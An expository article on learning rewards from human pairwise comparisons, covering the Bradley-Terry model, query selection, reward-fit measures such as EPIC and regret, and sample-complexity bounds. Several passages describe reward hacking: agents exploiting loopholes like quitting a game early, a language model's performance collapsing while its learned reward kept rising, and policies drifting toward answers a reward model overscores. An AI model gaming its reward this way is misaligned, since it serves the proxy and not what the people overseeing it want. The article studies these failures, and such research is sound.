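# Learning rewards from fewer human comparisons, and what it costs in reward accuracy

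## How an agent learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, on a reward that an algorithm infers from human judgements. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of answers, the algorithm has a numerical reward for training the agent. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot define it in a formula.

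It overlaps heavily with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), best known as a way of tuning large language models. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat RLHF as the broader term, which also covers corrections, numerical scores and comments in plain language, but they acknowledge that researchers often use the two names interchangeably.

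Human answers are slow and expensive next to computation, so a good deal of the research tries to get by with fewer of them.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: it maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number $R(s,a)$ that scores taking action $a$ in state $s$. A whole run of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H)$, is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it,

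$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

All of this assumes that someone has supplied $R$. In a video game, the score can serve as $R$, but a reward for a backflip is harder to write. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for a simulated one-legged robot, using backward rotation, height and a few other measurements. The robot trained on this formula did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human comparisons. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong formula may also exploit a loophole, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid negative rewards. Demonstrating the task is an alternative to writing a formula, but few people can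 show a one-legged robot how to move.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the loop that much later work has kept. It has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The reward comes from a reward model, a neural network that holds the current best guess at what the person wants.
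2. The learner cuts short segments out of the agent's trajectories and shows them in pairs to a rater, the person who answers. Each request is a query, and each answer is a label.
3. The learner refits the reward model to the labels collected so far, and the agent carries on training with the updated version.

The segments in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds. Most raters were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and an instruction to pick the clip "in which better things happen". They could also declare a tie or say that they couldn't tell.

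The agent learns only from the reward model's estimate of the true reward, so labelling, reward fitting and policy training have to continue together. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that the early labels did not cover, where the reward model has to extrapolate. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The drawback of continued refitting is that each refit changes the reward the agent is learning to maximize.

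### From answers to numbers

A label is a choice between two clips, and the agent needs a number for every step. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the rewards that the model predicts over segment $\sigma$. The probability that the rater prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is then

$$\hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma_1) - \hat R(\sigma_2))}}.$$

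The log-odds of preferring the first segment equal its total reward minus the second segment's. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

To fit the model, the learner minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the labels,

$$L = -\sum \left[ \mu_1 \log \hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1) \right],$$

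with $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the rater chose the first segment, and the reverse if the rater chose the second.

Suppose the reward model gives one segment a total of 3 and the other a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the rater prefers the other one, the loss is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the difference in totals is the gap between the predicted probability and the rater's answer, counted as 1 for the first segment and 0 for the second. Training therefore pushes the totals apart with a strength of 0.27 if the rater prefers the first segment, and pushes them together with a strength of 0.73 if the rater prefers the second.

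The formula shows two limits of learning from comparisons. First, totals of 103 and 102 would have given the same 0.73, so comparisons can't fix the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their model's output before training on it. Second, each label applies to a whole segment. A single label doesn't show which of the 25 steps in an Atari clip led to the preference, and the model can learn this only from many clips that share some features and differ in others.

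When a person judged two segments equally good, Christiano and colleagues put half the weight on each, which makes the loss smallest when the segments' predicted reward totals are equal. They discarded "can't tell" answers. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and loss but leaves out ties.

The formula is a claim about people, and it's easy to forget that. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes the point that the loss is underspecified until one has assumed some model of how preferences arise. Bradley-Terry is one such assumption. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, use another, the probit model, which replaces the formula's curve with the cumulative normal distribution. (With unit noise it puts the example above at 0.76, so the choice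 hardly matters there.)

Large differences in reward are more of a problem. Under plain Bradley-Terry, a rater almost never errs when one segment is far better, but real raters press the wrong key at some steady rate. If the totals differ by 10, a single slip produces a loss of 10 and can distort the whole model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the loss from any one label at about 3.

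### Why queries are scarce

Each of the 2017 Atari agents trained on one game for 50 million steps, and its raters answered 5,500 queries. Each query showed two clips of 25 steps, so the raters saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. Answering took them around five hours, at three to five seconds per query. Showing them every step would have taken a million comparisons and more than a thousand hours.

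A choice between two options also carries little information, at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note. Ten answers can therefore at best identify one reward function among 1,024 candidates. An answer carries a full bit only if the learner considers both choices equally likely and the rater answers without noise. If the learner is already 99% sure what the rater will say, the answer can carry no more than 0.08 bits. Pairs picked at random will include many with answers this predictable, which is the basic argument for picking them another way.

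Most experiments therefore fix a query budget, the total number of queries the rater may get, and compare methods within it. *UBP2* (2026) gives such a budget as the reason a learner has to optimise its queries. Wang and colleagues are more concerned that the labels for one task typically don't carry over to the next, so a robot that needs many skills needs many rounds of labelling. They call this a fundamental bottleneck.

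A query is a human intervention only in a mild sense, because the rater gives a judgement when the learner asks but doesn't control the agent's actions. In robotics, "intervention" usually means that a person takes over the controls. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) study this kind of intervention in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. A person watches the agent's predicted path and steps in when it seems to lead to a crash. The algorithm then turns the takeover into preference labels, assuming that the person would prefer the correction to the agent's own action at the current state and at the next few predicted states.

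The two kinds of intervention can be used in the same sort of loss, but they require different things from people. Someone who may have to take over must keep watching and be able to control the robot, and their correction may not be good. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm. They found that people stepped in when progress had stalled for a while, and that their corrections were often worse than demonstrations from scratch. With queries, the learner decides when to ask and what to ask about. From here on, "fewer interventions" means fewer queries.

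### Where the method came from

Two groups independently developed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) considered swarms of small robots, which had no good simulator. Experts couldn't demonstrate what a single robot should do, because the goal concerned the swarm as a whole, but they could watch and rank what the robots did. The robot demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, and an algorithm fitted a score to the rankings. The robot then used this score, plus a bonus for behaving unlike anything it had shown before, to find its next candidate. The researchers already wanted to use few rankings, aiming for a competent policy from a few dozen to a couple of hundred.

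*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011) ranks actions instead. The method tries each action available in a state, then follows the current policy to the end, and learns from the order of the results. It gets that order from a known reward, without asking a human.

Active selection came a year later, in Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *APRIL* (2012). The robot keeps every scoring function that is consistent with the rankings so far. For each candidate policy, it estimates the score of the better of the candidate and the best policy to date, averaged over those functions. It then demonstrates the candidate with the highest average. On a toy driving problem and a simulated cancer-dosing problem, this method caught up after 15 demonstrations with inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's own trajectory. The rankings in these tests came from a simulated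 rater, a program that answers according to a known goal. A great many later experiments also use simulated raters.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had their expert, also simulated, compare pairs of short snippets instead of complete runs. Both snippets began in the same state and were often only ten steps long. They tried two selection rules, which score possible queries so that the learner can pick the next one. Under one rule, the learner picks starting states where two plausible policies would behave very differently. Under the other, it picks the query whose answer should most change its beliefs.

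These systems handled small problems, with scores or policies built on modest sets of features. Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips but replaced the features with deep neural networks, which made it feasible to learn simulated robotics tasks with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games played from raw images.

### Four claims in a row

The argument for asking fewer but better-chosen questions depends on four claims, and it is only as strong as the weakest of them.

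1. Some queries teach more than others, and the learner can tell which before it asks. Wilson and colleagues found a case where this holds spectacularly: on a hill-climbing car problem, 50 chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones. On two of their other three problems, choosing barely helped. For one of these, a swinging robot, 25 random queries were already enough.

2. Asking those queries improves reward fit, the closeness of the reward model to the rater's true reward. With crowd-sourced human labels, the experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found no method whose chosen queries beat its random ones.

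3. A better-fitting reward produces better behaviour. Akrour and colleagues were careful here in 2012, and called an accurate estimate of the score only a means to a good policy. Kaufmann and colleagues point to a mismatch in the method itself: the learner fits the reward to predict comparisons and then uses it to train an agent, and a reward that is good for the one job may be poor for the other.

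4. Fewer queries mean less human effort. That follows only if queries cost about the same. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on whole trajectories, yet used less than ten times as much human time, because short clips are quick to judge. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) accordingly compares methods by minutes of feedback, not by the number of queries.

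## What it means for a learned reward to fit

The case for well-chosen queries requires that a better-fitting reward produce better behaviour. Whether it does depends on what "fit" means. Suppose an agent must choose one of 100 outcomes whose true values run from 1 to 100, and a learned reward scores every outcome correctly except the worst, which it scores at 101. Of the 4,950 pairs of outcomes, the reward misorders only the 99 that contain the worst one. It orders 98% of pairs correctly, but an agent that maximises it picks the worst outcome.

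Suppose a learned reward ranks the best of 100 outcomes first and the other 99 in random order. It correctly orders the 99 pairs that contain the best outcome and, on average, half of the rest, which is 51% of all pairs. That is barely better than guessing, but the agent still picks the best outcome and so loses no true reward.

The example is contrived, but the asymmetry it shows is general. Every pair counts equally toward accuracy, but the agent's choice depends only on which option the learned reward ranks highest. A learner can therefore reduce regret without improving the overall fit, as some experiments have found.

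### What comparisons leave open

A learned reward can differ from the true one in ways that never show up in a rater's answers. Some differences have no effect on what the agent does, and a sensible measure of fit should ignore those.

The simplest such change is to add a constant to the reward for every step, which, as the Bradley-Terry formula showed, leaves the predicted preference between clips of equal length the same. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe this shift as the only such freedom in ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning. (The freedom is more complicated when raters may also answer "incomparable", because the reward then needs several dimensions.) The constant does no harm if all episodes have the same length. It matters a good deal if the agent can end an episode early,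 because adding 5 per step rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and subtracting 5 rewards it for ending the episode as soon as possible.

Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward unless we know how noisy the rater is. We can account for that noise by multiplying the difference in totals in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor $\beta$, which represents the rater's consistency. If a rater picks the first segment 73% of the time, $\beta$ could be 1 and the difference 1, or $\beta$ could be 0.5 and the difference 2, because the answers determine only the product. The plain formula sets $\beta$ to 1, which fixes the scale by convention. Doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the result when training combines the reward with something else, such as a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy.

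A noisy rater can reveal more than a perfect one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves this for Bradley-Terry noise with a known $\beta$. A rater who never errs reveals only the order of the options. Suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C, and that the agent must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The order alone doesn't determine which choice is better. But if the rater picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, the gap between B and C must be much larger than the gap between A and B, so the agent should take B.

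Then there is potential shaping, a change to the reward that can look drastic and leave the best policy untouched. Assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, except for $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first of these fades to nothing over a long discounted run, and the second depends only on where the agent started. In a maze, for instance, shaping might pay the agent a point for each step towards the exit and charge it a point for each step back, and the agent would gain nothing by pacing to and fro.

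Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of whole trajectories can't detect shaping if all starting states have the same potential. Comparisons of segments can, because segments start in different states. In theory, unlimited comparisons between segments of every length, answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, determine the reward of every transition that can occur. This includes any constant added to every reward, which comparisons between segments of equal length would leave undetermined. Transitions that can't occur in training remain unconstrained, so the learned reward isn't guaranteed to be correct in a new environment where they can occur. These results assume infinite data and the right noise model, which no real project has.

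### Five measures

**Training loss** is the cross-entropy on the labels used to train the model. Computing it requires no extra data, but it is the weakest evidence of fit, since a large network can lower it by memorising the labels, including the wrong ones. If a rater picks the better segment 73% of the time, the true reward has an average loss of 0.58, so a model that reaches 0.2 on those labels has fitted the rater's mistakes. Cross-entropy on labels not used in training is more useful. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) reports it as a log-likelihood and notes that it has no direct interpretation, which makes it better for comparing methods than for judging one.

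**Held-out accuracy** is the share of unseen comparisons that the model orders as the rater did. It also needs only labels and has a ceiling, because even the true reward would score only 73% with the 73% rater. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra) puts the usual maximum for language-model reward models at 60–75%. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the model and how much from the raters.

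**Similarity of reward weights** applies when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R = w \cdot \phi$. It is usually measured as the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when they point the same way. If a robot's true weights are 2 for speed and 1 for safety, and the learned weights are 1 and 1, the similarity is 0.95. The robot chooses a route with features (3, 1) over one with (1, 2) under either set of weights. If a third route with features (2, 2.5) is added, the robot chooses it under the learned weights and loses 0.5 in true reward, although the similarity is unchanged. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* makes the same point in general terms: imperfect weights can still give the optimal solution, but a measure of lost reward holds only for the scenarios tested.

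**Distance between reward functions** extends the comparison to rewards of any form, neural networks included. The best-known version is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Its calculation has two stages. The first strips out potential shaping by converting each reward to a canonical form,

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m,$$

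where $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, it lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount. The second term does the same job for $s'$, and the last one removes any constant. The second stage computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

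$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so two rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive factor are at distance 0, and a reward is at distance 1 from its negative. *STARC* (2023) describes the same distance, perhaps more intuitively, as half the ordinary distance between the two canonical rewards after each is scaled to unit length.

**Regret** is the true reward that the agent forgoes by following the policy it learned,

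$$\text{Regret} = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi),$$

where $J$ is the expected return under the true reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the policy trained on the learned reward. It measures what one ultimately wants to know, but it also picks up the failures of the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it holds for one environment only. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B to C and a learned reward that ranks A, C, B. Regret is zero as long as the agent can reach A. Block the way to A, and it heads for C.

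| Measure | What it takes to compute | Needs the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The labels already collected | No |
| Held-out accuracy | Labels set aside from training | No |
| Similarity of weights | True weights on the same features | Yes |
| EPIC distance | Both rewards and a sample of transitions | Yes |
| Regret | A trained policy and the best policy | Yes |

### How far a small distance can be trusted

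Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC distance limits regret:

$$\text{Regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

Here $K$ grows with the mismatch between the coverage distribution and the transitions that the two optimal policies visit. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret, but when the distance isn't zero, the bound can be very loose. In the hundred-outcome example, with every outcome covered equally, the reward that leads to the worst outcome has a distance of 0.17, and the one that leads to the best has a distance of about 0.70, so EPIC ranks them the same way as accuracy does. For the reward that leads to the worst outcome, $K$ is 100 and the bound is more than 16,000, although the regret can't exceed 99. Low regret also doesn't guarantee a small distance, because in an environment where actions have no effect, any reward gives zero regret, however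 wrong it is.

The distance has predicted behaviour fairly well on less contrived problems. Gleave and colleagues used a maze in which a moving point must get round a wall to reach a goal. A reward learned from a simulated rater's comparisons was at a distance of 0.069 from the true reward. Policies trained on it had an average return of −5.57, against −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies averaged −27.3 and −30.7. The gap persisted when they moved the wall.

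They then designed a reward, *Mirage*, that the measure would wrongly rate as accurate. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration hardly ever reaches that spot, so on randomly explored transitions Mirage had a distance of 0.017, closer to the true reward than the reward learned from comparisons was. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4. When the sample mixed random and expert behaviour, the distance rose to 0.397, revealing the fault. Mirage shows the same problem as the 98% reward in a more realistic setting. A small distance means little unless the sample covers the places where the learned reward would lead an agent.

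A drawback of wider coverage is that it can include physically impossible transitions, for which a neural network's reward output is close to arbitrary. EPIC's canonical form can depend on these outputs. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for this and proposes a distance that takes the environment's dynamics into account.

An agent's good performance during training can also be misleading. In the maze experiment, the policies trained alongside the demonstration-based rewards did well, scoring −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found such relearning failures in preference-based learning too, with their severity depending on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories in the data. In the usual training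 loop, the final reward model has learned from labels on whatever the agent was doing at each stage, so a new agent may reach situations where the model is wrong.

The larger problem is that nobody has the true reward outside benchmarks. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) observes that reward learning is useful where one can't write the reward down, so EPIC alone is little help in evaluating rewards for real applications. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developers therefore tend to train a policy and have people judge its output. This is expensive and noisy, and because the people whose approval trained the reward also judge the result, whatever fooled them the first time may fool them again.

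Two methods partly address the lack of a known true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in reward to a very large set of human labels and measuring distances from that. If the stand-in is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, every distance is off by at most $\epsilon$. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead compares a person's preferences over distributions of trajectories with the preferences that the reward implies. These preferences carry more information than a ranking of single trajectories because they include choices such as trajectory B versus a gamble on A or C.

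### When the answers don't follow the model

All of this takes for granted that the rater has a true reward and answers according to Bradley-Terry. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop that assumption and ask what the standard training procedure then learns. Their starting point is the data's own preference distribution: for each pair of outcomes, the probability that the label favours one over the other. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average divergence between these probabilities and the model's, where each pair counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. (The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler kind, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.)

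If some reward can reproduce the probabilities that people prefer one option to another, training with enough data and a flexible enough model recovers those probabilities for the pairs in the data. Otherwise, training converges on the closest approximation, which depends on which pairs people compared.

Suppose a rater prefers segment A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. If the learner queries all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every segment the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. If it never queries A against C, it can match the other two pairs perfectly, but it then predicts that the rater prefers A to C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. This is a problem for active learning because, when a rater doesn't fit the model, the rule for selecting queries affects which reward the learner ends up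 with as well as how fast the reward improves. If the rater does fit the model, the rule affects only the speed, provided the queries still cover everything that matters.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data altered so that no Bradley-Terry model could match it. As the number of labels grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the scores, measured against the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did with unaltered data. But the average error in the predicted probabilities stopped falling at about 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data. More labels bring the model closer to the best Bradley-Terry approximation, which may still differ substantially from the rater's preferences.

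They also identify a risk in collecting data by editing a rejected answer to produce the preferred one. Bradley-Terry is guaranteed to be able to represent the preferences when, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws, and editing one to produce the other makes them dependent.

Even when the rater does follow the model, the pairs have to link the outcomes together. Suppose the learner compares kitchen tasks with kitchen tasks and garden tasks with garden tasks, but never one with the other. It can then add any constant to all the garden scores without contradicting a single label. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a connectivity degree, $\lambda$. For any two candidate rewards, it asks how visible their disagreement is in the compared pairs, relative to its size on the outcomes that matter at test time, and it takes the worst case. In the kitchen-and-garden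 example it is zero. Their bound on the share of test pairs ordered correctly is, roughly,

$$\text{Accuracy} \ge \Pr(|\text{true margin}| \ge k) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2 \lambda}$$

for any $k > 0$. The margin is the difference between two outcomes' true scores, $D$ is a constant, and Comp grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as labels accumulate. Wide margins leave room for error, and good connections keep the error small.

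The pattern on real data is suggestive. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and tested all four models on answers from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was the most accurate, at 82%. Two safety datasets had wide margins but poor connectivity to the test answers, and their models reached 74% and 75%. SHP had narrower margins but better connectivity, and its model reached 78%. However, the safety dataset with lower connectivity produced the slightly more accurate model of the two, and four datasets are too few to establish much of a trend.

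### Does accuracy predict trained behaviour?

Held-out accuracy is the measure practitioners usually have, so it matters whether it predicts how a trained agent behaves. In three recent experiments, the correlation between the two ranged from weak to very strong.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, covering factuality, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The paper also evaluates reward models in two practical uses, one of which is best-of-16 sampling, where a fixed language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers picked.

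For the other use, reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues trained one language model with 17 different reward models. The language model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before this training. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results. But among reward models that matched the language model's origins and training prompts, benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same final quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparison model trained directly on preference data. Reward models built from a different base model did much worse despite high benchmark scores, and so did those trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues attribute this to an on-policy effect, meaning that the reward model has to be accurate on the outputs of the policy being trained. They advise copying the recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.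 *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports them, finding that accuracy on RewardBench 2 is a much worse predictor of improvement than accuracy on prompts close to those used in training.

The example of the hundred outcomes helps to explain why accuracy matters more in best-of-16. When each learned reward chooses from 16 outcomes drawn at random, the 98% reward goes wrong only if the draw includes the worst outcome. This happens 16% of the time, and its choices are worth 80 on average. The 51% reward chooses the best outcome if it is in the draw and otherwise chooses at random, so its choices are worth 58 on average. With all hundred outcomes available, the 98% reward chooses the worst, worth 1, and the 51% reward chooses the best, worth 100. Heavier optimisation is more likely to find the outcome that a reward overestimates most, so its accuracy on the other outcomes matters less.

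*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out a justification before giving a verdict. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference labels (74.1% and 74.7%). Lai and colleagues used each to train the same language model. The language model kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed while its reward kept rising.

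A reward model's justification can be wrong even when its verdict is correct. In one illustration, a reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but picks it because it has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that didn't match a reference judgement, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across all the reward models tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.366 with the average performance of the models trained with them. The correlation rose to 0.947 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons also matched.

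The low figure needs some care. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with, and it seems to depend heavily on the one collapse. For the six other reward models whose results Lai and colleagues tabulate, the correlation works out at about 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.90 with the check on reasons. Accuracy did track the ordinary differences between reward models. What it missed was the disaster, and that is the failure one would most want a measure to catch. (The check on reasons has a weakness of its own, in that the same model, Gemini-3-Pro, both wrote the reference judgements and did the marking.)

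*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a robotics method that adds a short written reason to each label to keep the reward model from relying on the wrong feature. If the larger box is red in every training query, for example, a reward model can fit every label by colour and never learn that the labels were based on size. On one image-based picking task, a standard reward model ordered 83% of pairs correctly with the training colours and 17% after the researchers swapped them.

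Hwang and colleagues measured the correlation on simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They trained reward models on three tasks, with 2,000 simulated labels for each, and tested them on a fourth, unseen task. Accuracy on such unseen tasks correlated at 0.924 with the success of the trained policies. This figure comes from four training methods with three random seeds each, so it too is based on a small sample.

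Several differences in experimental design contribute to the different results. Hwang and colleagues measured accuracy on the task the robot then performed, whereas a general benchmark measures it on a separate set of prompts. On the new task, their four methods ranged from 55% to 66% accuracy, so the weakest were close to guessing. RewardBench 2 also separated useless reward models from usable ones, and stopped being predictive only above that level. R-Align's reward models were all well above it. Finally, Hwang and colleagues trained their policies on a fixed collection of recorded trajectories, which gave the robot little chance to find behaviour that the reward scored too highly. The language models in the other two experiments generated new answers throughout training, so they could drift towards answers that their reward models scored too highly.

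## How many comparisons theory says are needed

Suppose a delivery robot's true reward is its speed minus $w$ times the number of jolts to its cargo. The learner knows this formula but not the value of $w$, which lies between 0 and 1. It can show the rater two clips of the robot. The robot is faster by $c$ in the first clip but causes one more jolt. A rater who never errs prefers the first clip if $w$ is less than $c$, so the learner can tell from each answer whether $w$ is above or below $c$.

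The quickest method is bisection. The learner sets $c$ to 0.5, then repeatedly to the middle of whichever half remains. After 7 answers, the remaining range is 1/128 of the original, which is under 1%. If the learner picks $c$ at random, earlier answers already imply most of the new ones, and narrowing the range to 1% takes about 200 queries on average. For ten times the precision, bisection needs 3 more queries and random choice needs about 1,800 more.

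Ranking a list shows a similar gap. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ranking $K$ items takes on the order of $K^2 \log K$ comparisons if the pairs are random, and $K \log K$ if each pair is chosen based on earlier answers, as in a sorting algorithm. For 100 items, seeing every pair at least once takes about 45,000 random comparisons, while sorting takes roughly 600.

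### What noise does to the count

A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model chooses the first clip with log-odds $\beta(c - w)$, where $\beta$ is again the rater's consistency. The errors in $n$ independent answers partly cancel. Their sum typically grows as $\sqrt n$, and averaging divides it by $n$, so the error in the estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

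An answer reveals most when the rater is undecided. If $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers the first clip, the information in the answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 1/2$ and is close to zero when the rater is nearly certain. The typical error in $w$ is about

$$\frac{1}{\beta \sqrt{n \cdot \overline{p(1-p)}}},$$

where the bar means the average over the queries. For a true weight of 0.5, the number of queries needed to reach an error of about 0.01 works out as follows.

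| Rater | Best-placed queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 7 | 200 |
| $\beta = 20$ | 100 | 500 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 40,000 | 41,000 |

The first row uses the 1% range from above. In the other two, the best-placed queries have $c = w$, which a real learner can only approach. With $\beta = 1$, the rater never picks the better clip more than 62% of the time. Every answer is close to a coin toss, so choosing among queries gains little. In this example, selection helps only if the rater is consistent enough that a badly chosen query yields much less information than a well-chosen one.

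That pattern has at least one exception. In the simulated experiments of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), noise increased both the number of queries and the relative advantage of choosing them.

The same experiments show how many of the comparisons go towards ordering near-ties. To tell reliably which of two clips is better when their total rewards differ by a small amount $g$, a learner needs about $16/g^2$ answers from a rater with $\beta = 1$. A difference of 0.1 takes 1,600 answers, while a difference of 1 takes about 20. In the simulation, a learner with random queries needed 958 answers to order 90% of test pairs correctly. A rule based on information gain needed 563, and the best rule needed 413. On a test set without pairs whose rewards differed by less than 0.08, the best rule needed only about 50, so most of its labels had gone towards ordering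 pairs where a mistake would lose very little reward.

### Many features, and which of them the queries test

A realistic reward has more than one unknown weight. Suppose it is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $R(\tau) = \theta^\top \phi(\tau)$, and write $x_i$ for the difference between the features of the two options in query $i$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the standard bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

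$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights, $\hat\theta$ is the vector that best fits the labels under the Bradley-Terry model, $n$ is the number of labels and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C$ is a constant that depends on how large the rewards can be. The square root is the same as in the single-weight example. The number of labels needed for a given error grows roughly in proportion to $d$, the number of features.

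The norm $\lVert v \rVert_\Sigma$ means $\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}$, which here is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs that the rater compared. The bound therefore limits the error on other pairs only to the extent that they resemble the compared ones.

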